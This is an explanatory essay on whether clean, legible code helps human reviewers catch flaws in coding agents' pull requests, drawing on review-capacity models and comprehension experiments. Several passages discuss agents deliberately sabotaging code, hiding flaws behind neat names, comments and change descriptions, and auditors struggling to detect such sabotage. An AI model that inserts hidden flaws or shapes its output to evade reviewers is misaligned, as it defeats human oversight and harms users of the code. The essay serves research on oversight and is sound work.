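# Does readable code help people oversee autonomous coding agents?

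## What is being asked and what would answer it

A coding agent is a language model with tools that reads, edits, runs and submits code with little step-by-step direction. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares the work of five such agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin and GitHub's Copilot, with that of human developers. Typically, a person describes a task in a few sentences and the agent returns a set of changes to the existing code, which somebody then has to decide whether to accept. Programmers have long held that clear, well-organised code is easier to check. If that is also true of agents' work, tidy code is a safety measure as well as a convenience. But tidy code may mostly make the agents cheaper and faster, and do little to help the person who checks their work.

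### From task to pull request

Teams keep a program in a shared repository and usually don't let anyone change the main copy directly. Instead, the person or AI that wrote a change opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that needs approval before it joins the main code. A reviewer reads it as a diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes, and then approves it, asks for revisions or rejects it. Code review is much older than coding agents, but it is now also a way to oversee them, since it may be the only point at which a person examines what the agent did before the code goes into use. This only works if someone does the review, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites findings that many AI-written pull requests get none.

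A task from Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, illustrates how a reviewer could miss an agent's mistake. Genie, an open-source program that launches computing jobs, records a timer for each launch. When a launch fails, the record does not show which step failed, so the agent has to add a tag that identifies the step. Trivedi and Schmitt scored the agent's work with automatic tests, but in an ordinary team a colleague would review the change. Suppose the diff adds forty lines, which list the step names and set the tag wherever the launch code catches an error. Every line looks reasonable, but the launch code catches some errors twice, first near the failure and again in an outer block around the whole procedure. In the outer block, the agent's new line overwrites the right tag with a vaguer one, which the task description forbids. To notice the problem,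 the reviewer must know how the two blocks nest, and the diff may show only one of them.

This is a functional defect, meaning that it makes the program behave wrongly rather than just making it hard to read. It is also delocalised, meaning that a reader can recognise it only with information from other parts of the program. The reviewer may see the nesting in a minute if each launch step has its own short function with a sensible name, but may never look if the launch is a single method of several hundred lines.

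A single pull request can now contain a large amount of work. One measure of this is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was added in August 2025. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A later METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a reviewer can face hours' worth of skilled work that took the agent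 far less time. In earlier follow-up work, METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic checks, so a reviewer is still needed when the tests pass.

### Legibility and how studies score it

Codebase legibility is how easily a reader can work out what the code does and why. It depends partly on layout, which includes indentation, spacing and line breaks, and partly on names. Trivedi and Schmitt contrast a method called `normalize_query` with one called `_xfm_q2`. Function size also matters, since a reader can hold a short function in mind but not a deeply nested method of 2,000 lines. So does modular structure, which is how the program is divided into components and how much a reader of one component has to know about the others. Documentation, meaning comments and explanatory notes, gives reasons that the code does not.

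The meaning of "readability" varies. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, use "legibility" for visual features such as spacing and "readability" for structure and meaning. The broader sense of "readability" covers both, plus documentation and high-level design, which their review left out. These qualities can also conflict. For example, splitting a long method into helpers makes each piece easier to read but gives the reader more pieces to look through.

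Code that suits a person may not suit a coding agent. Agent legibility is how easily an agent can find and use what it needs in a repository. Distinctive names help an agent because it can quickly search thousands of files for an exact match. A person reading a diff is concerned instead with whether a function's behavior matches its name.

Researchers who compare clean code with messy code often use one of three scores to measure the difference. The simplest is the number of rule violations found by static analysis, which checks code automatically without running it. An analyser such as SonarQube applies a long list of rules, for example against duplicated logic or dead code, and reports each violation. Trivedi and Schmitt divide the count by the length of the code. In their experiment, the messier version of Genie has 10.81 violations per thousand lines and the cleaner version has 1.28.

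Cognitive complexity is a score meant to track how hard code is to follow. It rises with nesting and breaks in the flow of control. In its usual form, each loop or condition adds one point, plus one more for every level of nesting around it. Three conditions in a row score 3, while a loop containing a condition that contains another condition scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

CodeHealth, a metric from the company CodeScene, scores each file of code from 1 to 10. According to *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026), the tool checks for "code smells", patterns that tend to signal poor design, such as deep nesting, duplicated code or one class that does everything, and combines their number and severity into a score. It checks Python files for 25 of these smells. A file at 9 or above is Healthy, one from 4 up to 9 is in the Warning band, and one below 4 is an Alert. The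 paper also reports that, in earlier work, CodeHealth agreed with human judgements of maintainability better than competing metrics did, and better than the average human expert.

These scores do not always move together. The messier Genie is about eight times worse than the cleaner one on rule violations, but their cognitive complexity per thousand lines is nearly the same (23.5 against 22.2). In another of Trivedi and Schmitt's pairs, a private codebase, cognitive complexity differs more than sixfold. "Messy" can therefore mean different things even within one experiment. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, the company behind SonarQube, and Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene. Both companies have a commercial interest in the finding that their scores matter.

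All three scores describe the text of the code, not how well people understand it. An analyser can check that a name follows a convention, but it can't easily detect that a function called `validate_input` validates nothing. For someone looking for flaws, a clear but misleading name is arguably worse than an unclear one.

### Honest errors, sabotage and three different outcomes

An honest error is a flaw that whoever wrote the code, human or AI, did not intend, while sabotage is a flaw they put in on purpose and do not disclose. The same line could come from an agent that overlooked Genie's outer block or from one that wanted failures to stay hard to trace. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked people to audit whole research projects for sabotage, which they defined as deliberate action that would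 lead a project to a wrong main conclusion. They told auditors not to count messy style, mistakes the researcher had corrected, or reasonable errors that did not change the conclusion. They also write that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

A reviewer can reject a bad change without knowing whether the agent made an honest mistake or sabotaged the code. The difference matters afterwards, because a mistake calls for a fix, while sabotage casts doubt on everything else the agent has submitted. It also affects how much readable code helps the reviewer. Honest mistakes are presumably most common where the code was hard for the agent to write, but a saboteur chooses where to put the flaw and often writes the names, comments and change description that the reviewer reads.

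Discussions of clean code and agents often conflate three outcomes that need separate measurements. The first is whether the agent succeeds, which studies usually measure by its pass rate, the share of tests or tasks that its finished code passes. The second is the agent's cost, which they measure in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes and that its operator pays for. The third is whether a human catches problems in the result, which neither pass rates nor token counts measure directly. For example, Trivedi and Schmitt found that cleaner code cut token use by 7 to 8% and left the pass rate about the same, but their experiment had no human reviewers.

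Some arithmetic shows how the outcomes interact. If a team receives N pull requests, a share p of them contains a flaw, and reviewers catch a share d of the flawed ones, then the number of flawed changes that get through is

N × p × (1 − d).

If an agent submits 200 pull requests, 10% are flawed, and reviewers catch 60% of those, 8 flawed ones get through. If cleaner code halved the agent's error rate, 4 would get through, even with reviewers no better at catching flaws. If cleaner code only made the agent cheaper, and the team responded by taking 400 pull requests, 16 would get through, or more if hurried reviewers caught a smaller share. A benefit for the agent can therefore make the code base safer or less safe, and the effect on reviewers must be measured separately.

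### Counting what reviewers catch

The d in that formula is the detection rate, the share of real flaws that a reviewer finds. Computing it requires knowing how many flaws there were, which nobody knows for ordinary software. Some experimenters therefore plant flaws in the code. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) divides the number of true defects that reviewers found by the number planted. Others use bugs that came to light in real projects, as *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) does in a test of AI reviewers. The best of them caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a change was merged and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. Both figures leave out bugs that nobody has found.

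A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of sound changes wrongly flagged as flawed, because a reviewer who objects to everything has a perfect detection rate. Suppose a reviewer reads ten pull requests, four flawed and six sound, and gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The flawed ones get 90, 70, 40 and 20. The sound ones get 80, 50, 30, 15, 10 and 5. If the reviewer blocks everything above 60, they block two of the four flawed changes and one of the six sound ones, for a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 35 raises the detection rate to 75% and the false positive rate to 33%, but the reviewer is no better at telling flawed changes from sound ones.

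AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the bar is set. It is the chance that the reviewer rates a random flawed item as more suspicious than a random sound one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one flawed and one sound change. The flawed change has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75.

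Shenoy and colleagues' auditors reached 0.59. When the researchers flagged every project with a sabotage score of at least 54%, they caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the others. Lowering the threshold to 30% caught 82% of the sabotaged projects but wrongly flagged 73% of the others. Half of the projects in that exercise contained sabotage. The researchers calculate that if only one in a hundred did, about 1.6% of the audits that flagged sabotage at a 50% threshold would be correct.

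Raising an alarm is also easier than finding the flaw. Shenoy and colleagues gave auditors full credit only if they understood the sabotage well enough to propose a fix that would remove it. A reviewer who rejects the Genie change because its step names are ugly blocks the defect without detecting it, and may approve the next version with the defect still in it.

### The experiment that would settle it

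An experiment to answer this question would start with a minimal pair, meaning two versions of a repository that behave the same and differ only in how clean the code is. Trivedi and Schmitt built six such pairs by having agents degrade or clean up existing repositories, with tests to confirm that behaviour stayed the same. Researchers would then collect changes that coding agents wrote, prepare a sound and a flawed form of each, and put both forms into both versions of the repository. Some flaws would be errors that agents really made, and others would be sabotage designed to slip past a reader. The researchers would randomly assign the resulting pull requests to professional reviewers, give everyone the same fixed time, and show no reviewer the same change twice. Each reviewer would record how suspicious the change looks, where the flaw is and how to repair it. Any difference in detection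 rate, false positives or AUROC between the clean and messy versions would be the effect of legibility on oversight.

A change to a 400-line method and the equivalent change to a small helper cannot have the same diff, so "the same change" has to mean the same behaviour and the same flaw. If the agent wrote its change afresh in each version, it might make different mistakes in each, and the experimenter could not tell whether the agent had made fewer errors or people had caught more of them. The main comparison therefore needs the same flaws in every version. A separate run in which the agent works freely would show the combined effect on errors and detection.

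The other obstacle is sample size. Shenoy and colleagues collected 104 audits from 25 people, with up to 90 minutes of active work on each, but the 95% interval around their AUROC of 0.59 runs from 0.37 to 0.77. By the standard formula, an experiment needs nearly 400 independent reviews of flawed changes in each version of the repository, plus reviews of sound changes, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 50%.

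Most of the evidence covers only part of this design. Several experiments show people diffs or pull requests but vary something other than how readable the code is. *First Come First Served* (2022) varies the order of the files, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) varies whether a pull request mixes unrelated changes, and *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) varies how much an AI assistant explains to the reviewer. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) has a similar subject, with planted faults and up to ten minutes for each of four short Python files, but it varies whether a label marks the code as AI-generated. Trivedi and Schmitt compare cleaner with messier code but measure only what the AI does with it, as do Borg and colleagues. Shenoy and colleagues use deliberate flaws, random assignment and a time limit, but don't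 compare clean and messy versions of the code.

Many studies vary how legible code is to human readers, but most don't test whether legibility helps them find faults. Of the 54 that Oliveira and colleagues reviewed, 40 had people provide information about the code, such as its output or purpose, and 30 collected their opinions. Only ten had them find and fix bugs. Applying these results to an agent's pull request means assuming that people who understand a snippet better also notice more of its faults, and that this advantage holds in a large repository where an agent wrote the latest changes.

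## Why clear structure could help a reviewer, and why it might not

Clear code may help a reviewer by letting them leave more of it unread. If a function's name accurately describes what it does, the reviewer doesn't have to open it and can spend the time on parts that need closer reading. The main objection is that the flaw may be in the part the reviewer skipped.

### Working memory, and names that readers take on trust

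To check a change, a reviewer works through part of the program in their head. For the Genie change, they need to remember which error the launch code has just caught, which block caught it and what the tag held before. People can hold only a few such facts in mind at once. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of how file order affects code review, summarises earlier research finding that building a mental model, following a change across several files and reasoning about bugs spread across the code often demand more than working memory can hold. A reviewer who must also remember that `_xfm_q2` normalises a query may forget a fact they need to find the flaw.

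Clear code removes only some of this load. Cognitive load theory distinguishes the load from the material itself, from its presentation, and from building lasting understanding. Better names and shallower nesting reduce the load from presentation, but they don't simplify a complicated billing rule. If the memory argument is right, clean code should help most with flaws in logic that is simple but badly presented. If reviewers read clean code faster but still missed the same flaws, limited memory probably wasn't the reason.

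The closest direct test so far is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), whose 385 participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. This fits the argument, but the participants were judging a suggested revision, which is easier than searching a whole change for a flaw. Results from AI reviewers are weaker support. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that the CodeHealth score predicts how many tokens agents use to review a pull request, but warns against calling this cognitive load, since a human reviewer relies on familiarity with the module and a mental model built up over time.

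A clear function name leaves readers with less to remember because it lets them skip the function's body, but they can then miss a bug in the code they skipped. Suppose an agent adds a function called `remove_expired_sessions` that compares two dates the wrong way round and deletes the sessions still in use. A reviewer who sees the call in the diff knows what the function is for and may never open it. If the agent had called it `proc_s3`, the reviewer would have had to read the body, where the bad comparison takes up one line. An experimenter could give the same flawed function a clear name for half the reviewers and a meaningless one for the rest, and log who opens it. The concern is justified if the clear name leads fewer people to open the function and fewer to find the flaw. If they open it just as often, the clear name does no harm.

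The risk is greater for new names than for old ones. Colleagues have called an established function for years and would probably have noticed if its name were misleading. With a new function, the agent that chose the name also wrote the code that may be flawed.

### Modules a reviewer can check one at a time

The classic argument for dividing up a program well is in *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1971; journal version 1972). Parnas's example is a small program that builds an index. It reads lines of text, makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

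Parnas divides this program in two ways. The conventional division has a module for each processing step (input, shifting, alphabetising and output), plus one that runs the others in order. The modules work on shared data in memory, so they all depend on its format, which packs four characters into each machine word. In the other division, a single module stores the lines and hides how it does so. Other modules call its functions to get, for example, the third character of the second word in line five.

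If a programmer decides to stop packing the characters, every module has to change in the conventional division, but only the storage module has to change in the other, which follows a principle called information hiding. Each module hides a design decision, and the rest of the program depends only on the module's interface, meaning the functions it offers and their specified behaviour.

If an agent changes how characters are packed but forgets to update the alphabetiser, the conventional program produces a scrambled index. The reviewer won't see the alphabetiser in the diff, because the agent didn't change it. With information hiding, this mistake cannot happen because the alphabetiser never handles packed characters. The reviewer only needs to check the storage functions against their specification.

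Parnas expected modular programming to make systems easier to understand, because a person could study one module at a time. But he argued from two versions of a worked example and did not measure how well anyone reviewed either. He also warned that having many modules is not enough. The conventional version already has small parts with well-defined interfaces, and the systems that people most often cited as cautionary examples were also highly modular. Both of his versions could therefore get the same score on a measure of how short their functions are.

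To test the claim, researchers could show some reviewers only the changed module and its neighbours' interfaces, and give others the whole repository. If both groups catch the same flaws, checking one module at a time works. In ordinary review, people often look beyond the change. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, logged 292 reviews at a company with about 20 developers, and in 55% of them the reviewer opened files outside the change. The log doesn't include how modular the code was, so we can't tell from it whether better boundaries would have made opening those files unnecessary.

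Dividing a program also separates code that a reader may need to see together. In Parnas's preferred version, a reader who wants to know why the index prints a wrong word has to follow the problem from the output module to the shifter and then to the storage module. Each module may look correct on its own even if one counts lines from zero and another from one. Inspection experiments on object-oriented programs have found that readers miss defects spread across several parts of the code more often than defects confined to one place.

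Review tools can make this worse. They usually list changed files alphabetically, so two halves of the same logic can end up far apart in the diff. The median review that Baum and colleagues logged covered 11.5 files. Their interviews and survey suggest that the best order mainly groups related parts. A fair test of the objection would keep the names and logic the same and vary only the number of files. Splitting the logic across more files might well help reviewers catch local flaws but make them miss more of the delocalised ones. The net effect would then depend on which kind agents produce more of.

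### Regular code, odd changes and unearned trust

A handler that silently discards an error is easy to notice when every service in a repository handles errors the same way, but if the repository already has nine ways of handling errors, it looks like one more. There is some evidence that buggy code is unusual. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) used a statistical language model to measure how unpredictable code from ten Java projects was. Buggy code tended to be less predictable than other code, and inspecting the least predictable lines found bugs about as efficiently as using some well-known bug-finding tools.

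That work predates coding agents, and it measured how unpredictable code was to a model, not to a reader. An agent's mistakes may not look odd. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compares human-written and AI-generated code, describes generated code as often compact and regular, and advises reviewers not to concentrate only on excessive complexity. In the Genie example, the line that overwrites the tag in the outer block looks just like the correct lines in the inner blocks.

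A survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company suggests the same. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked a subset of them how review had changed since AI began writing code. Subtly incorrect code had become more common according to 40% and less common according to 26%. For code that breaks the team's conventions, 33% said more common and 34% said less. If those impressions are right, subtly incorrect code has become more common but unconventional code has not. An experimenter could check this by sorting real flaws in agents' code into those that break a local pattern and those that follow it. Clean surrounding code should help reviewers find only the first group, so if that group is small, the argument for clear structure is sound but not very useful.

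Messy code also has many features that look wrong but aren't, such as a duplicated check or an unused variable. If a reviewer has an hour and spends four minutes on each harmless oddity, eight oddities leave 28 minutes for everything else, while two leave 52. Clean code should therefore lead to fewer false positives, and to more real problems found if the reviewer spends the extra time on the same change. If reviewers find no more problems but finish sooner, the benefit is speed. They may also use the time for something other than looking for bugs. Of the reviewers Newman and colleagues asked, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent.

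Tidy code may also make reviewers less careful. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a causal theory of review from practitioners' blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, using language models for the first round of qualitative coding. They propose that "surface plausibility", their term for code looking clean and idiomatic, makes reviewers read less deeply and so catch less. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

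It is plausible, because neatness used to be better evidence of correct logic than it is now. A person who took care over names had often taken care over the logic as well, but an agent can produce neat code whether or not the logic is right. The survey has a similar result for pull request descriptions, which have improved even though developers' understanding of their changes seems to have declined. In the survey, 47% of developers said descriptions lacked needed context less often than before, and 20% said more often. But 49% said a change's author was now more often unable to explain or justify it, and 26% said less often.

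Scepticism could compensate, as Agarwal and colleagues also propose. In a survey of 239 practitioners, reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 64.9% said they start with less trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones, and 61.1% said they want more evidence before approving them. But reviewers may not act on this scepticism. When Singh and colleagues labelled revisions as coming from a human or an AI, the label had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions. Reviewers also can't adjust for AI authorship they don't notice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help.

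An experimenter could use AUROC to separate a reviewer's trust from their judgement. Suppose clean code lowered all of the earlier reviewer's suspicion scores by 30%. If they still blocked only changes scoring above 60, they would catch one flawed change instead of two, yet their AUROC would still be 0.75. If clean code instead lowered suspicion mainly for sound changes, AUROC would rise, and the extra trust would be deserved.

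The arguments so far don't consider an author who wants the flaw to get through. Saboteurs often write the names and comments, so neat code is no evidence of good intent. Rules that the saboteur cannot change are a better defence. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI repository in which automatic checks control which layers of the program may depend on which others, and require concerns such as authentication to enter through a single interface. Code that reached authentication by another route would fail a check before anyone read it, though code that left out the authentication call might not. Experimenters could test whether structure helps against saboteurs by letting the people who plant flaws study the clean repository first. If reviewers still catch more flaws there than in the messy version, the structure itself is limiting where a flaw can hide.

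### A model of review capacity

All these arguments concern a reviewer who is looking at a change. The earlier formula for flaws that get through also assumed that somebody reviews every pull request, but teams have limited hours. The following model is illustrative, and its inputs are not measurements. It uses f for the share of changes that are flawed and p for the detection rate:

escaped flaws = n × f × (1 − c × p)

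Here n is the number of changes a week and c is the share of them that people review. If the team has H hours a week for review and each review takes t hours, then c = min(1, H/(n × t)). The team reviews every change if it has time, and otherwise as many as the hours allow.

Suppose 10% of changes are flawed and the team has 30 hours a week for review. In a messy repository with 40 changes a week, each taking an hour to review, the team can review 30. Four of the 40 are flawed, and on average three of those get reviewed. If reviewers detect 50% of the flaws in the changes they review, they catch 1.5 and 2.5 go undetected. Now suppose clean code cuts the time per review to 0.8 hours and raises the detection rate to 60%.

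| | Changes a week (n) | Hours per review (t) | Detection rate (p) | Share reviewed (c) | Flaws caught | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messy code | 40 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Clean code | 40 | 0.8 | 60% | 94% | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Clean code, more changes | 60 | 0.8 | 60% | 62.5% | 2.25 | 3.75 |

In the last row, legibility makes each review faster and more accurate than in the messy repository, but total oversight is worse because the team reviews a smaller share of the changes and more flaws escape. One flaw escapes for every 16 changes in both cases, but the last row has 50% more changes.

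Reviewers catch 2.25 flaws in both clean cases because they have already used all their hours. Every extra change is merged unread, with a 10% chance of containing a flaw. With these numbers, the clean repository loses its advantage over the messy one once the team takes more than 47.5 changes a week, an increase of less than a fifth. If cleaner code also helped the agent make fewer mistakes, the share of flawed changes would have to fall from 10% to about 6.7% to bring the 60-change case back down to 2.5 escaped flaws.

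Clean code makes oversight worse only if it causes the extra volume. If the team would take 60 changes a week anyway, 4.5 flaws would get through with messy code and 3.75 with clean code, so cleaning up would still help. Trivedi and Schmitt's token saving of 7 to 8% would not raise the volume much on its own. A team that used all of it for more changes would go from 40 to about 43.5, and 2.1 flaws would get through, still fewer than in the messy repository.

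Real teams can be far more overloaded than the one in the model. The median developer surveyed by Newman and colleagues spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review, so 30 hours is the work of three to five people. Keeping up with review had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) quotes a team that received 30 pull requests a day across six reviewers, or about 150 a week. If each reviewer spent eight hours a week on review and each review took 0.8 hours, they could properly review 60 of them.

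The time per review can also change. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, which sells software analytics, on teams that use AI heavily. These teams merged 98% more pull requests, but the average pull request was 154% larger and review time rose by 91%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. Either effect could cancel out the time clean code saves.

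In the model, reviewers also skip changes when they run out of time, whereas many real reviewers would skim. In the survey, 47% of respondents said that they now review less thoroughly than they want to more often than before, while 19% said they do so less often. There was no significant change in how often a pull request was merged before they could review it. If the detection rate falls in proportion to the time spent, skimming all 60 changes lets through 3.75 flaws, the same number as skipping some. If reviewers find flaws faster in the first minutes of a review, skimming lets through fewer.

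Reviewers may also choose what to read. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends matching the amount of review to the risk of the change. If five of the six flaws were in the 37.5 changes that the team can review, reviewers would catch three and the other three would escape. Choosing changes this way works only if people can tell which ones are risky before reading them, and polished code may make this harder.

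A stricter policy is to merge only changes that a person has reviewed. *Beyond Code Generation* objects that this caps the agents' output at human capacity. In the model, the cap is 30 changes a week for messy code and 37.5 for clean code, so clean code lets the team merge 25% more changes. In both cases, 1.5 flaws escape.

The OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes instead organised its repository to be legible to agents first, accepting code that does not always suit human taste. It merged an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. As output grew, human capacity to check it became the bottleneck. The team made human review optional and passed almost all reviewing to other agents. Lopopolo does not report how many flaws got through.

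## Experiments on how well people understand code

If messy code is hard to check because people have limited memory, they should misread it more often than clean code that does the same thing. Researchers usually test this by changing one feature of a short program and asking people what it prints or where the bug is. Some small patterns in C have very large effects, other features have none, and some change how fast people read but not how often they answer correctly.

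### Small patterns that mislead readers

Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, looked for the smallest pieces of code that make people misjudge what a program does. They call these pieces atoms of confusion. One of their examples is a short C program that, with the names changed, comes down to two lines:

```c
#define LIMIT 64 - 1
int doubled = LIMIT * 2;
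```

A reader who takes `LIMIT` to be 63 expects `doubled` to be 126, but it is 62. C replaces `LIMIT` with the text `64 - 1` before it calculates anything, so the calculation becomes `64 - 1 * 2`, and the multiplication comes first. The clear version contains `64 - 1 * 2` directly.

Suppose an agent wrote the confusing version and meant the result to be 126. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake and approve it. They would be more likely to notice the missing brackets if the calculation were written out.

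Gopstein and colleagues took 19 potentially confusing patterns from the winners of a contest for obfuscated C programs. They asked 73 people to work out by hand what programs with and without these patterns would print. Each person saw 84 programs, which averaged four lines. Fifteen of the 19 patterns made wrong answers significantly more common.

| Pattern | Example | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
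| Number in an unexpected base | `printf("%d", 013)` prints 11 | 0.60 |
| Assignment used as a value | `V1 = V2 = 3;` | 0.42 |
| Macro that changes the order of operations | `LIMIT * 2`, as above | 0.36 |
| Increment inside an expression | `V1 = V2++;` | 0.34 |
| Missing braces | `if (V) F(); G();` | 0.14 |
| Dead or repeated code | `V1 = 1; V1 = 2;` | 0.03 (not significant) |

For the number in an unexpected base, the share of correct answers differed by 60 percentage points between the two versions. Dead code made almost no difference, although analysers such as SonarQube report it as a violation. Two repositories with the same number of violations could therefore differ greatly in how often readers misunderstand their code.

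In a second experiment, 43 people worked through four larger programs from the contest, with neutral names and tidier layout. When the researchers removed the confusing patterns, people were five times as likely to get the whole output right and gave up a quarter as often. These programs were originally written as puzzles, so the benefit in ordinary code is probably smaller. But *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found the same patterns about once every 23 lines in 14 large C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel.

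The result partly carries over to Java. Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, tested 14 of the patterns on 132 computer science students. With seven of the patterns, students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make mistakes. When the students saw both versions side by side, they found the version with the pattern more confusing or less readable for ten of the 14, so their impressions did not fully match their error rates.

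Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, listened to five students and nine professional programmers as they worked through eight snippets each. Some gave the right output without understanding the code, and many errors came from parts of the snippet unrelated to the pattern under study. The 2017 figures, which measure how often people predict the output correctly, are therefore only a rough guide to how well they understand the code. A reviewer can likewise approve a sound change for the wrong reason, and the misunderstanding can go unnoticed until it leads them to approve a flawed one.

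### Names and the search for a defect

Experiments on identifier names come closer to code review, because several ask people to find a defect. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017) timed how long 72 professional C# developers took to find one. Each developer saw six snippets, with names that were full words, abbreviations or single letters (*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, 2022). *Understanding Digits in Identifier Names* (2022) reports that comprehension was 19% faster with full words.

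Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, compared single words with longer, more informative names. Their participants searched 27-line Java snippets, one of which turns `text_in_notation` into `textInNotation`. It contains this line:

`convertedInput += lowercaseFirstLetter(singleWordParts[i]);`

The line should capitalise the first letter of each later word but makes it lower case. In the version with short names, the same line reads `result += lowercase(parts[i]);`. The 88 developers in the analysis found defects of this kind about 29.5 seconds, or 14%, faster with the longer names. The effect was small (a standardised difference of 0.27) and only just statistically significant. Names made no difference when people searched for a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, which they can find without understanding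 the code.

More experienced programmers seemed to benefit most. Their average time fell from 208 to 160 seconds, while the average for less experienced programmers fell from 238 to 226, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers note that their analysis cannot show whether the two groups really differ. Their "experienced" group had a median of only eight years of programming, counting time as students.

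These experiments provide much less evidence on whether good names help people catch more defects. Schankin and colleagues found no difference in failed attempts, but they had excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts or more than ten minutes. Of the 148 people who finished, 88 remained after these and other exclusions. The experiment therefore left out many of the people who failed to find the defect, who matter most for a detection rate.

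Scanniello, Risi and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code*, found that using full words instead of abbreviations for names in code made no difference to how long people took to fix faults or how correctly and completely they fixed them. Their four experiments had 100 participants in total, 84 students and 16 new employees of software companies. The programs had about 200 to 1,400 lines and two to six planted faults each, and the researchers removed all comments.

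The results may disagree because some shortened names lose more information than others. A programmer may learn almost as much from `mobNum` as from `mobileNumber`, but learns less from `parts` than from `singleWordParts`. The type of fault may matter too. Scanniello and colleagues planted faults through small mechanical changes, such as swapping one operator for another, and a wrong operator may not contradict any name. The camel case defect does contradict one, because it is odd to call a function that lowercases letters when converting to camel case. If this is right, good names help most with faults that make the code conflict with its stated purpose.

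Readers may also compensate for poor names. Scanniello and colleagues watched six professional developers fix faults and found that they worked more methodically and looked at more of the surrounding code when names were abbreviated. Six people are too few to establish this, but the finding is consistent with the concern that clear names encourage reviewers to skip code.

In the model of review capacity, if good names cut the time per review by 14% and left the detection rate at 50%, the team with the messy repository and 40 changes a week could review 87% of changes instead of 75%. About 2.3 flaws would go undetected each week instead of 2.5. Even this improvement assumes that a time saving measured on 27 lines of code applies to an hour-long review.

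### Tangled code and oversized classes

*A large scale empirical study of the impact of Spaghetti Code and Blob anti-patterns on program comprehension* (Politowski, Khomh and colleagues, 2020) examined larger features of code than names and operators. Spaghetti Code is code with tangled structure, and a Blob is an oversized class that does most of a program's work. In the study, 133 participants at three universities completed 372 tasks. A single Blob or one case of Spaghetti Code had little effect on how well people understood the program. With two cases of either, people took longer, gave fewer correct answers and reported more effort.

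This matters for agents because they change a repository many times. If the harm appears only once problems accumulate, a reviewer could reasonably accept each untidy change and still end up with code that nobody can check well. However, the experiment compared only one case with two, so it cannot show how the harm grows beyond two.

A feature's effect also depends on the code around it. In *Investigating the Readability of Test Code Combining Scientific and Practical Views*, Winkler, Urbanke and Ramler (2024) studied automated tests, which reviewers often rely on when judging an agent's work. They gathered 14 readability factors from research papers and practitioners' writing, then varied some of them in an experiment. The factors they varied significantly affected readability in half of the test cases.

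### What confuses people and what confuses models

A coding agent would be better at writing for human reviewers if it were confused by the same code as they are. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's response to code with recordings of people's brain activity. The recordings came from an earlier experiment in which 24 people read Java snippets with and without atoms of confusion.

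The researchers measured the model's perplexity, which is how unexpected each piece of text is to the model. If a model assigns the next symbol a probability of one in four, its perplexity there is 4. In one snippet, moving a decrement into a larger expression raised the highest perplexity in that part of the code from 1 to 555. In people, the researchers measured a brain signal that appears around 600 milliseconds after someone looks at something plausible but unexpected.

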